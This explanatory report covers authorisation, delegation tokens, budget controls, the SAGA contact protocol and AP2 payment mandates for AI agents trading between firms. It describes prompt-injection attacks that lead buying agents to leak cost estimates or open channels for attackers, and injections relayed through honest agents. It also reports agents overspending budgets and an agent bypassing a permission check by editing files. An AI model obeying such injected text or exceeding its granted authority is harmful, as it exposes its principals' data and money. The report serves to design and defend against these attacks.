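| Scope (optional) | Which permissions the new token should carry | Ordering bearings |
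| Expiry (in the response) | How long the new token lasts | Ten minutes |

The server checks the tokens it receives. The clerk's token may contain a field naming who is allowed to act for the clerk, which the server can use to decide whether to go ahead. If it does, it signs a new token with the clerk as the subject and the sourcing agent as the actor. Without an actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which makes the sourcing agent look like the clerk. Even with an actor token, the standard lets the server choose whether to name the actor.

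An actor field can contain another actor field, so the new token could list the sourcing agent as the current actor and, inside that entry, the buying agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, a service deciding on access must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so a supplier that distrusts one of them can record its name but may not refuse the order on that ground. Any check on earlier actors has to happen when the authorisation server decides whether to issue the token.

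Token exchange can record the original chain of delegation in nested actor fields, so Prakash (2026) overstates the problem in *AIP* by claiming that it leaves no record. But the record is optional, and it is the server's account, without signatures from the agents involved. The standard also does not require the new token to carry less authority than the old one. As Muruaga (2026) stresses in *Bounded Agents*, recording a chain of delegation does not limit the authority passed along it.

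### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that authority can stay the same or shrink each time someone delegates it, but never grow. To state it formally, treat each grant as the set of acts that it permits. Let G(0) be the clerk's own authority and G(1) to G(n) the grants along the chain. The last agent's effective authority is then the intersection of all of them, meaning the acts that every grant permits:

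E(n) = G(0) ∩ G(1) ∩ … ∩ G(n)

Suppose the clerk may order bearings and seals for up to $20,000 until Friday, and passes all of this authority to the buying agent. The buying agent then grants the sourcing agent authority to order bearings and motors for up to $25,000 until Thursday. The sourcing agent can order only bearings, for up to $20,000, until Thursday, because each new grant can remove permitted acts but cannot add any. An attacker who takes over the sourcing agent therefore gains no more authority than that agent had.

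Muruaga extends the rule to prohibitions. Each step in the chain keeps only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both it and the previous step permit. Lists of forbidden combinations of actions are merged, so a prohibition that one agent adds applies to every agent further down. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one step to the next, and tests an implementation in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The proof assumes that attackers cannot compromise the software that computes and enforces the limits. When a chain crosses several firms, they have to agree on whose software to use.

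A system can also reject an excessive grant outright. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for trees of agents that will not create a sub-agent if the requested permissions exceed the parent's. Trimming the request instead would let work continue, but the sourcing agent might then spend a day negotiating for motors it has no authority to buy.

Attenuation cannot correct a first grant that was too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that select an agent's permissions by how closely they match the meaning of its task. This matching may depend on a language model's judgment. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening those permissions, but it cannot verify that they were the right ones to grant.

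### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a working connection to the authorisation server at every step. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the buying agent narrow a token without contacting the server. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key.

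The marketplace picks a secret key K, gives the token an identifier and computes the first signature:

sig(0) = HMAC(K, id)

To add a restriction, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

sig(i+1) = HMAC(sig(i), restriction)

The marketplace gives the buying agent the identifier and sig(0). The buying agent adds "bearings only", which produces sig(1), and then "at most $12,000", which produces sig(2). It sends the sourcing agent the identifier, both restrictions and sig(2), but not the earlier signatures. When an order arrives, the marketplace starts from K, recomputes the signatures using the listed restrictions and compares the result with sig(2). It also checks that the order meets both restrictions.

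If the sourcing agent deletes "at most $12,000" from the list, the marketplace's calculation ends at sig(1). The sourcing agent would have to present sig(1), which it never received and cannot derive from sig(2). It can still add a restriction of its own, because doing so requires only sig(2).

Macaroons suit a marketplace that both issues and checks its tokens. A supplier that wants to check a token itself needs the secret key K, which would also let it create a token without any restrictions. Prakash therefore describes every party that verifies macaroons as a potential forger. The supplier could ask the marketplace to check each token, but then it depends on the marketplace being online.

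Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures to avoid sharing a secret. The marketplace signs a first block that contains the original permissions and a new public key, and gives the buying agent the matching private key. The buying agent uses that key to sign a second block containing the restrictions and another new public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. The supplier can verify every block starting from the marketplace's public key, but cannot use that key to create tokens.

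Prakash's protocol, AIP, builds on Biscuit. Each delegating agent also identifies itself and the recipient, gives a reason for the delegation and signs the block with its own key. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond to verify. In ten runs in which one agent delegated a task to another, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to about 2.7 seconds of work. The added time is therefore unlikely to be the reason firms don't check whole delegation chains.

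The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, 100 of each of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed the other two, exceeding the permitted number of delegations and leaving the reason for a delegation blank, because they have no rules on either. A dishonest agent could still pass the protocol's check for a reason by writing a false one. Prakash designed the attacks and ran the tests on one computer, and has not tested the protocol between organisations.

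South sees a trade-off between token exchange and tokens that agents can narrow offline. Token exchange puts policy in one place and makes authority easier to withdraw, but adds a delay at each step. Tokens narrowed offline avoid the delay, but are hard to recall once several agents hold copies.

### When valid limits add up to too much

Suppose the buying agent may spend $20,000 in total and gives each of two sourcing agents a token with a $12,000 limit. Both tokens are valid attenuations, since $12,000 is less than $20,000, but together the agents can spend $24,000. Attenuation compares each agent with the agents above it in the same chain, whereas a total budget also depends on spending in other chains. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that two agents can hold the same permission when only enough budget remains for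 one of them to use it. Restrictions added offline cannot settle which one.

Even one agent can overspend if nobody keeps a running total. In AIP, the budget is a ceiling written on the token, and the verifier does not add up past purchases, so one sourcing agent could place two $12,000 orders with the same token. Prakash leaves enforcement of the total to the software that runs the agents. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents exceeded their budgets.

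One remedy is to split the budget. The buying agent gives one sourcing agent $12,000 and the other $8,000, and its own balance falls to zero. The shares must total no more than the original amount. Several systems already do this inside a single program or runtime. *Token Budgets* uses the rules of the Rust programming language so that code that tries to spend a budget after splitting it will not compile. *L3M* includes a proof that the system will not lend a sub-agent more than its parent has left.

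Subtracting what a parent agent gives a sub-agent from what the parent holds is simple but easy to get wrong. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a software library for agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with $20,000 could give a sub-agent minus $5,000 and then have $25,000. The developers fixed this in the next version.

Splitting a budget between agents can block an order that the total remaining budget would cover. If one sourcing agent has $2,000 left and the other has $3,000, neither can place a $4,000 order, although the manufacturer has $5,000 available. A shared counter avoids this. Both agents can keep their $12,000 ceilings, but every order first draws on a common balance of $20,000. Once one agent has spent $12,000, the other can spend at most $8,000.

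Agents that rely on a shared counter can't safely spend when they can't reach it. Suppose $5,000 remains and both sourcing agents lose their connection to the counter. Neither can tell whether the other has already spent the money. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can let both keep spending the same unallocated money without risking an overrun. Unless someone reserved the money for one of them in advance, both must wait.

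Lost messages cause a further problem. Suppose one sourcing agent sends a $12,000 payment and receives no reply. After a while the counter treats the payment as failed and restores the balance to $20,000. The other agent spends $12,000, and then the first payment goes through. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the money reserved until there is reliable proof that the payment succeeded or failed. If no proof ever arrives, it permanently removes the amount from the available budget. Zhu and Wang checked the design with a model checker, which explores the possible sequences of events in a limited model, and by deliberately crashing parts of a two-process system. Spending stayed within the budget in every sequence they evaluated, but they did not test the protocol in production.

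If the sourcing agents belong to different firms, those firms and the manufacturer also have to agree on who runs the counter. The manufacturer has the strongest interest in an accurate total, but every supplier would have to check with the manufacturer's server before accepting an order. The marketplace operator is more neutral and already sees the orders on its own platform, but not those the agents place elsewhere. A bank can limit how much money leaves the manufacturer's account, but an agent may commit the manufacturer to a purchase long before payment is due.

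Splitting the budget makes this easier, but someone must still keep a running total to stop a sourcing agent from spending the same $12,000 with each of three suppliers. If the agent's own firm keeps that total, the manufacturer has to trust the firm to report it honestly. Zhu and Wang's proofs don't cover a dishonest record-keeper, because they assume that the parties running the ledger and the payment gateway follow the protocol.

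### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority at the request of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose the marketplace runs an invoice agent that can read every member's invoices, and a supplier's agent asks it to summarise a competitor's invoice. The database receives the request from the invoice agent, which has permission to read the invoice, and returns it. The supplier has obtained a competitor's prices without stealing a password or forging a token.

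Delegation tokens can prevent this. The invoice agent would have to present a token showing that it is acting for the supplier, and the database would allow only actions that both the agent and the supplier are permitted to take. The supplier isn't permitted to read the competitor's invoices, so the database would reject the request. This protection fails if the invoice agent also has a full-access key it can use instead.

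The intersection rule also doesn't help when the deceived agent acts for someone who has the authority. A prompt injection in a supplier's quote could lead the buying agent to email the manufacturer's cost estimates to an outside address. If the manufacturer has given its agent permission to read the estimates and to send email, every check on the chain of authority will pass. Preventing the leak requires rules about which acts an agent may combine and where information may go.

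### Requirements for a whole workflow

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats delegation as part of a broader problem, which is keeping access rules intact while agents pass on tasks, retrieve data and combine results. Permissions may change while a task is under way. Combined results may also reveal more than their sources do separately. For example, one sourcing agent may know the manufacturer's order volumes and another its delivery dates, and an agent that sees both may be able to infer the launch of a new pump. Tallam derives seven requirements:

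1. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions.
2. Every delegation is explicit, limited and open to audit.
3. The system checks an agent's authority each time it retrieves data, as well as at the start of the task.
4. The organisation can forbid particular combinations of data, and the system enforces this before it releases a result.
5. A single record covers all the authority used in a task, and a reviewer can understand it without consulting live systems.
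6. The organisation deliberately chooses when the system rechecks permissions.
7. After a violation, the system can find every result that depended on it.

Tallam finds that no existing framework meets all seven. Prakash's tokens make delegation explicit and supply part of the record, but they do not control combinations of data, a problem Tallam considers unsolved in general.

Tallam's evidence comes from three failures on one production platform, none of which involved an attacker. In the first, the software failed to confine a user's session to a shared workspace and let the user continue with wider access. In the second, it reported that it had set up the workspace limits when it had not. In the third, add-on agents could present valid credentials even though nobody had verified the software they were running. The first two were mistakes in ordinary error handling, which a better token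 format would not have fixed by itself. Engineers responded to them by making the system reject a request whenever it could not apply the limits. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from a single system do not prove the wider theory.

### Standards for delegation between companies

Inside one firm, a single authorisation server can issue every token in a chain. Between firms, the supplier needs a reason to accept tokens from the manufacturer's server, and both firms must interpret the tokens' fields the same way. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a chain of delegations that a recipient could verify cryptographically.

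Several IETF proposals address parts of this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existing standard permits nested actors but lacks common rules for extending, disclosing and validating the chain. It defines six profiles, including some that disclose the whole chain and others that disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure could matter to a manufacturer that does not want suppliers to know which sourcing firms it uses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe the acting agent across several kinds of OAuth token, with cross-organisational agents in mind. In another draft, Transaction Tokens for Agents, tokens carry the identities of the user and the agent through a series of services. Prakash points out that it is designed for services within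 one trust domain, and Zhu and Wang add that it does not keep a running balance.

The proposals by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and have no standing as IETF standards. Such drafts expire after about six months unless a new version replaces them. McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December 2026.

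MCP uses OAuth 2.1 to control an agent's access to an MCP server. South explained in October 2025 that this does not specify how the server gets permission to use the next service, and that developers often write their own code for that step. If the sourcing agent calls an MCP server that then books freight with another company, MCP's authorisation rules cover only the first call. Prakash adds that the OAuth tokens carry no record of the delegations that led to the call.

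Zhou and Zhang describe the permissions standardised in MCP and A2A as coarse. Such a permission might let an agent place orders, but not specify that it may buy only bearings, for at most $12,000, until Thursday. Firms that want such a limit to hold across a chain of agents currently have to agree on a format themselves or let a marketplace issue and check the permission tokens.

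## What keeps an agent within its permissions when it deals with outsiders?

Valid tokens alone won't stop the buying agent from sending the manufacturer's cost estimates to a supplier. The manufacturer also needs a rule that forbids this, and must decide where to put that rule.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the written instructions given to the agent's language model. The model chooses its next step based on all the text it receives, including the rule and anything the supplier has sent. It usually follows the rule, but it cannot reliably distinguish the text it must follow from the rest.

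The alternative is to enforce the rule in the ordinary software around the model. To send an email, a language model writes out a proposed action, with a recipient and an attachment, and other software carries it out. If that software first checks the recipient and the attachment against the rule, the estimates will stay inside the firm however often an attacker persuades the model to propose leaking them. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) traces this arrangement to the reference monitor, an old idea in computer security. A reference monitor is a small, tamper-proof component that guards a resource and that every request has to pass through.

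Besanson also argues that a finite penalty is generally no substitute for a hard limit. If an agent weighs a $5,000 penalty for overspending against the savings from a bulk order, it will overspend whenever the order saves more than $5,000. A hard limit in the payment software removes that option.

Making every request pass through the check is hard. Tallam reports an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something never reached the check because the agent carried them out by editing files. The check is an automated classifier, and on deliberately ambiguous cases it missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have caught. So moving a rule out of the prompt helps only if the software checks every way the agent can act and applies the rule correctly.

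### One request, from question to decision

Suppose the selling agent writes that it could offer a better price if it saw the manufacturer's forecast for the next quarter. The buying agent's model proposes to send the file. Before anything leaves the firm, the software establishes five things:

1. Who is involved: the buying agent, the clerk it acts for, and the supplier that would receive the file.
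2. What the action is: sending a file outside the firm.
3. Which data it affects: the forecast, which carries the label "confidential planning data".
4. Which rule applies: an approved supplier may receive a forecast only if a purchasing clerk agrees.
5. What happens next: the software allows the action, refuses it or asks a person. Here it shows the clerk the file and the recipient, and waits.

The same policy would treat other requests differently:

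| The selling agent asks for | The manufacturer's rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity in the current order | Approved suppliers may receive it | Allow |
| Next quarter's forecast | A clerk must agree | Ask the clerk |
| The cost estimates | No supplier may receive them | Refuse |

The buying agent had permission to read the forecast, but Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. They add that an approval can become outdated, so the software has to check again before sending, in case the firm has since dropped the supplier. One design in their survey ties each approval to an exact description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only an operation that matches the description, so an agent can't get approval for one file and send another.

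### The main restrictions

A list of permitted counterparties is the simplest restriction. The software connects only to the firms on the list, so a stranger's message never reaches the model. But the list has to cover every channel. Reid and colleagues recount a demonstration in which Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection, through which it then accepted messages from the attacker's bot. They advise that an agent treat any link or address from a counterparty as text and never connect to it. A strict list also prevents a buying agent from finding new suppliers, which may be a large part of the reason for using the agent.

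Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data that its task requires. The manufacturer could have one agent that reads quotes, with no access to email or cost estimates, and another that places orders and never sees a supplier's free text. A malicious quote could distort the first agent's summary but could not make it send anything, even if nobody noticed the attack. Least privilege is harder to apply when a task's needs aren't known at the start. Zhou and Zhang explain that agents often discover which tool or file they need only after seeing intermediate results. The first grant of permissions must therefore let the agent find out what it needs while limiting what can follow.

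A fixed message format limits what a counterparty can send. If a quote consists of a part number, a quantity, a price and a date, and the marketplace's server drops everything else, an attacker has little room to insert an instruction. Real trades rarely fit such a strict format, and once it includes a field for remarks, an attacker can write instructions there. Firms can filter that field for text that resembles an instruction. They can also have a second model paraphrase it, which Reid and colleagues expect to disrupt attacks as they pass from one agent to the next.

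Labels let a firm write rules about where data came from. The software marks the cost estimates as confidential and the supplier's quote as outside text, and it keeps the marks attached when the agent copies or combines the data. A result carries the labels of everything that went into it:

labels(result) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

A summary of the estimates and the quote is therefore both confidential and partly from outside the firm. One rule can keep confidential text inside the firm, and another can prevent outside text from determining which account receives a payment. The agent can still use outside text when making decisions. For example, it may look up the price of a bearing in a supplier's catalogue, but it can't treat anything in the catalogue as approval for the purchase.

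Labels are hard to use because a language model's output may depend on anything it has read. After the model reads one message from a supplier, a cautious system has to label all of the model's later output as outside text, and soon the rules block nearly everything. To avoid this, a firm can have a separate model read the message. Reid and colleagues describe a quarantined agent that paraphrases outside text and has no permission to act. A stricter version would return only specific values, such as a price, in a form that software can check. Labels also have no effect at another firm unless its software reads and enforces them.

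Placeholders keep sensitive details away from the model. The selling agent's model might see "customer 17" in place of the name and address on an order. Software outside the model keeps the list that links the two, and it fills in the real details, for instance on the freight firm's booking form, only after the check has approved the recipient. Nobody can get the model to reveal an address it has never received. But the model also can't detect that the address is on an island without a lorry service, so someone has to decide which facts it needs. The case for placeholders is based on how the software works, not on measured results.

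Reid and colleagues recommend human approval for irreversible or high-value transactions, which include many dealings with other firms. For a purchase, the software holds the order, shows a clerk the supplier, quantity and total, and proceeds only if the clerk agrees. It should take these details from the pending order itself, because a misled model may describe the order wrongly.

### SAGA: permission to make contact and permission for each request

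In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that lets an agent's owner decide who may contact the agent and how many requests they may then make. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. In the bearing trade, an employee of the supplier would first register as a user, and an outside identity service would confirm that the employee is a real person.

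The employee then registers the selling agent. The registration includes the agent's network address, a certificate, a long-term public key, a stock of one-time public keys that the employee has signed, and a contact policy. The agent keeps the matching private keys. The policy lists patterns of agent names and the number of one-time keys for each. For example, it might allow 10 keys for any agent from the manufacturer and 15 for the manufacturer's buying agent. The most specific matching rule applies, so the buying agent gets 15, and an agent that matches no rule gets none.

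When the buying agent wants a quote, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The buying agent asks the Provider for access to the selling agent.
2. The Provider checks the contact policy and the number of keys that the buying agent has left. If both permit contact, it sends the selling agent's details and a single one-time key, and lowers the count by one.
3. The buying agent checks the signatures on the details and the key. The two agents then open an encrypted connection and verify each other's certificates.
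4. The buying agent presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration, which the selling agent verifies.
5. Both agents compute a shared secret.
6. The selling agent creates a token, encrypts it with the secret and sends it. The token contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, a maximum number of requests and the buying agent's long-term public key.
7. The buying agent attaches the token to every request. The selling agent checks that the token belongs to the buying agent, has not expired and has requests left.

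The two agents deal with each other directly until the token expires or runs out of requests. The buying agent then has to go back to the Provider.

The agents derive the shared secret using Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Let s be the private half of the one-time key and b the buying agent's long-term private key. The public halves are g^s and g^b, where g is an agreed number and all calculations use remainders after division by a large prime. The buying agent computes (g^s)^b and the selling agent computes (g^b)^s. Both get the same secret, g^(sb), which someone who sees only g^s and g^b cannot feasibly compute.

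With 15 keys and 10 requests per token, the buying agent can make at most 150 requests before the supplier has to renew its allowance. An intruder who takes over the buying agent can make only the requests that remain. The supplier can reduce that number by changing the contact policy, which prevents the intruder from obtaining new keys.

In the 2025 text, Syros and colleagues argue that SAGA is secure by going through possible attacks one at a time. They assume that the cryptography is sound, that the Provider follows the protocol and that the identity service can recognise a real person. In the version published by the NDSS Symposium, a security conference, they claim formal security guarantees for the token mechanism. Such guarantees cover who can obtain and use a token, but not what an agent with a valid token writes in its requests.

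In tests with eight kinds of hostile agent, SAGA blocked seven, including agents with expired tokens, agents using another agent's token and agents outside the contact policy. The eighth held a valid token, so SAGA let it in, restricted only by the expiry time and the cap on requests. The supplier therefore still needs to check each action that a request would trigger.

SAGA adds little delay. For m requests and a limit of Q requests per token, Syros and colleagues model the added time as

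(round trip to the Provider + 7 milliseconds of cryptography) × m/Q, with m/Q rounded up.

If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds and each token covers 10 requests, SAGA adds about 1.6 seconds to 100 requests, or 16 milliseconds per request. For agents in Asia and Europe and a Provider on the US west coast, the team put the overhead at 0.165 seconds per task. The three test tasks were scheduling a meeting, compiling an expense report and writing a blog post. They took between 28 seconds and six minutes, so the overhead was below 0.6 per cent of each task's time. The agents completed all three, but three tasks are too few to show that SAGA never interferes with agents' work.

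SAGA's weak point is the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) showed that a compromised Provider could skip the identity check, hand out extra one-time keys or quietly discard an owner's changes. The strongest remedy is to run several copies of the Provider and require enough of them to agree on each operation, but this cut throughput for the most common requests to about 1 per cent of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserved about 95 per cent, and having auditing agents send it test requests preserved about 85 per cent. Monitoring and auditing catch a dishonest Provider after it has misbehaved, so a marketplace might run multiple copies only for its most sensitive agents, as in the hybrid design the paper suggests. SAGA also lacks a protocol for several Providers to work together,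 so it suits a single marketplace better than the open internet.

### How an honest counterparty passes on an attack

A buying agent can receive an attack from a supplier that means no harm, even when every check in SAGA succeeds. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a public parts catalogue. The selling agent reads the catalogue while preparing a quote and copies the planted text into its message. The supplier's software signs the message, and the manufacturer's software confirms the signature. The buying agent's model then reads the instruction as part of a quote from a known supplier. The signature shows that the supplier sent the message, but not who first wrote the words or whether the model should follow them.

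*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls this cross-agent injection. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) explains that agents typically trust one another's messages and nobody filters them, so a familiar sender can make the injection more dangerous. It also describes work by Lee and Tiwari, who showed in 2024 that an instruction can spread by making each agent that reads it pass it on. Attackers are already trying to reach agents through public text, with 506 injection attempts documented on Moltbook in 72 hours.

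If the supplier's software labelled the catalogue text with its origin, the manufacturer's software could treat it as outside text despite the valid signature. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking origins this way whenever one agent hands data to another, partly because it helps investigators find the source of a compromise. But the manufacturer would depend on the supplier to label the text correctly.

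### What the experiments measured

In InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 working as a single agent followed injected instructions in 24 to 47 per cent of cases. More recent experiments compare groups of agents with and without enforced limits.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 50 variants of each of 14 types of attack on three language models and reported the highest success rate among the three. In the baseline, the agents' only defence was written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers then added four defences: signed messages with a record of their origin, filters on each agent's inputs and outputs, software limits on each agent's tools, and monitoring for unusual communication. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

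| Route of the attack | Instructions only | Plus signed messages | Plus tool limits | Plus all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools | 43% | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 1.2% |
| The coordinating agent | 28% | 18% | 16% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. The 4.2 per cent figure is uncertain because the four rates in the last column average about 3.2 per cent when weighted by the number of attack types, but the drop is large with either figure.

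Tool limits blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 34 per cent of the time. An attack could succeed without a forbidden tool, for example by corrupting the results that one agent passed to the next. Permissions reduce the damage a misled agent can do but don't prevent attackers from misleading it.

The large gain from signed messages may not carry over to dealings between firms. Paul and Nandy reason that attackers cannot forge a signature by injecting text, but an honest agent that relays a planted instruction routinely signs it. The experiment was also limited to six agents in one pipeline and to language models from 2024, and the researchers did not report how many legitimate tasks the protected agents completed. Their attacks did not change once testing began, but they cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers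 who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

Tallam summarises two experiments that deal more directly with rules about data and actions. Palumbo and colleagues recorded which tool calls, results and messages depended on one another, and had a monitor apply fixed rules to that record. Compliance with policy rose from 48 to 93 per cent across several leading models. Sharma and colleagues used each task's description to work out which calls a service should expect. Their system completed every harmless task and raised a warning for every injected attack. Tallam gives no sample sizes for either experiment, and the second system's perfect score on its designers' own tests is weak evidence that it would detect attackers who had studied it.

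Besanson ran a simulated purchasing task 50 times with different random starting values, comparing runtime enforcement with alternatives such as later audits and output filtering. With exact rules, enforcement allowed no violations of hard limits. This follows almost directly from the design, since a check that refuses every order above a ceiling will let none through. More usefully, Besanson also introduced errors into the rules and the enforcement software, and found that the remaining violations increased with those errors. A manufacturer that adopts such a system would do well to focus on testing the rules.

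### Valid messages with two meanings

Dealings between two firms can also go wrong without any attack, if their systems interpret the same word differently. "Deadline" can refer to dispatch or to arrival, and "authorised" is at least as ambiguous. Suppose the buying agent marks an order "authorised" because the clerk has allowed it to reserve stock. The supplier's system takes the word to mean that the manufacturer has agreed to pay, and starts production. Both systems accept the message because the field exists and "authorised" is a permitted value. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure, since each agent acts correctly on its own reading and neither reports an error. An attacker who knows about the difference can also exploit it.

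The marketplace can reduce the risk by defining terms in its rules. For example, it might replace the single status with two, one for permission to reserve stock and one for a commitment to pay a stated total. But this helps only with the terms that someone thought to define.

The agents can also confirm terms before committing their firms. The selling agent should state the consequences of the order, for instance that production will start today and that cancelling tomorrow will cost $3,000, because each side would again interpret the word "authorised" in its own way. The buying agent can check these consequences against its instructions or refer them to the clerk. Joint tests with invented orders would reveal some of the remaining differences in interpretation before money is at stake. For differences the tests miss, Reid and colleagues suggest a clause that sets out how to settle disputes,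 since each principal can otherwise insist that its own agent acted correctly.

### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions can make an agent much less useful. Reid and colleagues observe that firms often get an agent past their risk assessors by narrowing what it may do until only procedural tasks remain. Filters also stop harmless messages. The classifier in Paul and Nandy's experiment had a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent, and a typical workflow involved 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message independently, about 30 per cent of harmless workflows would set off at least one false alarm. The delay was modest by comparison, at 225 milliseconds on top of 4.8 seconds.

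Frequent approval requests take up people's time and make careless approval more likely. Tallam cites a delegation protocol by Chen that let agents carry out 79.5 per cent of actions on their own, blocked 14.4 per cent and referred 6.1 per cent to a person. At that rate, an agent that attempts 1,000 actions a day would refer 61 of them for approval. Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to reduce this number. People can set reusable rules for what to allow, refuse or ask about, and agents can consider those rules while planning so that they avoid steps that need approval. Both methods shift some of the risk from approving actions to writing the rules.

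Checking messages one at a time also misses secrets that leak gradually. Suppose the manufacturer would pay at most $17,300 for an order, and the supplier knows only that the limit lies between $10,000 and $20,000. The selling agent asks whether $15,000 would be acceptable, then $17,500, and so on. Each truthful answer is harmless enough for the policy to permit it, but each halves the range:

remaining range after n answers = $10,000 / 2^n

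After ten answers the supplier knows the limit to within $10. A SAGA token that is good for ten requests would be enough.

Tallam cites a related attack that splits a forbidden request into subtasks that each look harmless. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 14 business scenarios. To counter such attacks, the software has to check each disclosure against earlier ones. The manufacturer could allow three answers about price in each negotiation, which would leave a range of $1,250. It could count them per firm so that a supplier can't reset the count by using a new agent. But its software can count only what the manufacturer's own agents have disclosed. If the supplier combined those answers with delivery details from the freight firm, no check inside the manufacturer would detect it.

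## How do payment systems tie an agent's purchase to its owner's approval?

When the buying agent pays for bearings by card, the manufacturer, the supplier, the bank that issued the card and the card network must all accept the payment. Contracts already connect them, and they have procedures for disputes, but those procedures rely on a person pressing the "buy" button. A bank that receives a $15,000 charge from an agent can't tell whether the clerk wanted the bearings or the agent misread an instruction.

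The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has approved. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies what each party must check, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds worked examples.

### A purchase that the clerk approves on the spot

Suppose the clerk asks for $15,000 worth of bearings and stays at the desk to approve the order. The purchase takes eight steps:

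1. The buying agent fills a cart. The supplier's software signs a checkout, which lists the goods and prices that the supplier commits to.
2. The agent asks a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the firm's card, for the payment options and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate and sends both to a trusted surface, which is an approval screen. AP2 requires ordinary software, not a language model, to run this screen.
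4. The screen shows the clerk the order and the card. The clerk confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it, sometimes together with the card network, and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier's software checks that the clerk approved the same checkout that the supplier signed.
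7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The card's issuer then approves or declines the payment, and can first ask the clerk for further confirmation in a banking app.
8. The supplier and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The two mandates contain the same hash, under different names:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = SHA-256(signed checkout)

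An agent therefore cannot use the approval for one cart to pay for another. The payment mandate lists the payee, the amount and the card but not the goods, so the bank does not have to learn what the manufacturer buys. AP2 requires a random element in the supplier's signature so that the bank cannot guess the order from its hash.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard, covers its use of AP2 in *AP2 Mandates*. According to that document, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

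The clerk may sign the mandates with their own key, or the company that provides the agent may sign them with its key if the other parties trust that company. The company's signature shows only that the company vouches for the clerk's approval, so an intruder who controlled the company's key could approve orders the clerk never saw.

### A purchase approved in advance

The clerk can also approve limits before any order exists, by signing what AP2 calls open mandates. For the bearing trade, the limits might look like this:

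| Limit | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Two named suppliers | The supplier |
| Goods | 500 bearings of either of two types | The supplier |
| Amount | At most $15,000 per order | The credential provider and card network |
| Total budget | $60,000 | The credential provider and card network |
| Frequency | Once a week, at most four times | The credential provider and card network |

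The open mandates contain the buying agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them. When stock runs low, the agent assembles an order and signs the final mandates itself. It presents these with the clerk's open mandates, showing each party only the limits that party needs to check. If a supplier can't tell whether an order meets the clerk's conditions, it can return an error that brings the clerk back to approve the finished order.

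To apply the limits on frequency and total budget, the credential provider has to keep track of earlier payments under the same mandate. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting further open mandates until it has received a rejection of the previous ones, but a compromised agent could ignore that rule. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists the reuse of one mandate for several purchases among the 48 threats it identifies in AP2.

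AP2's current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the buying agent delegates to an outside sourcing agent, the firms need a separate way to pass on the clerk's limits.

### Evidence in a dispute, and who bears the loss

If the manufacturer disputes the charge, an investigator can collect the two mandates and the two receipts. The investigator recomputes the hash of the signed checkout, then checks that both mandates contain it and that each receipt contains the hash of its own mandate. If everything matches, the documents can serve under AP2 as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. It would then be hard for the supplier to claim that it had quoted a higher price, or for the manufacturer to deny the order.

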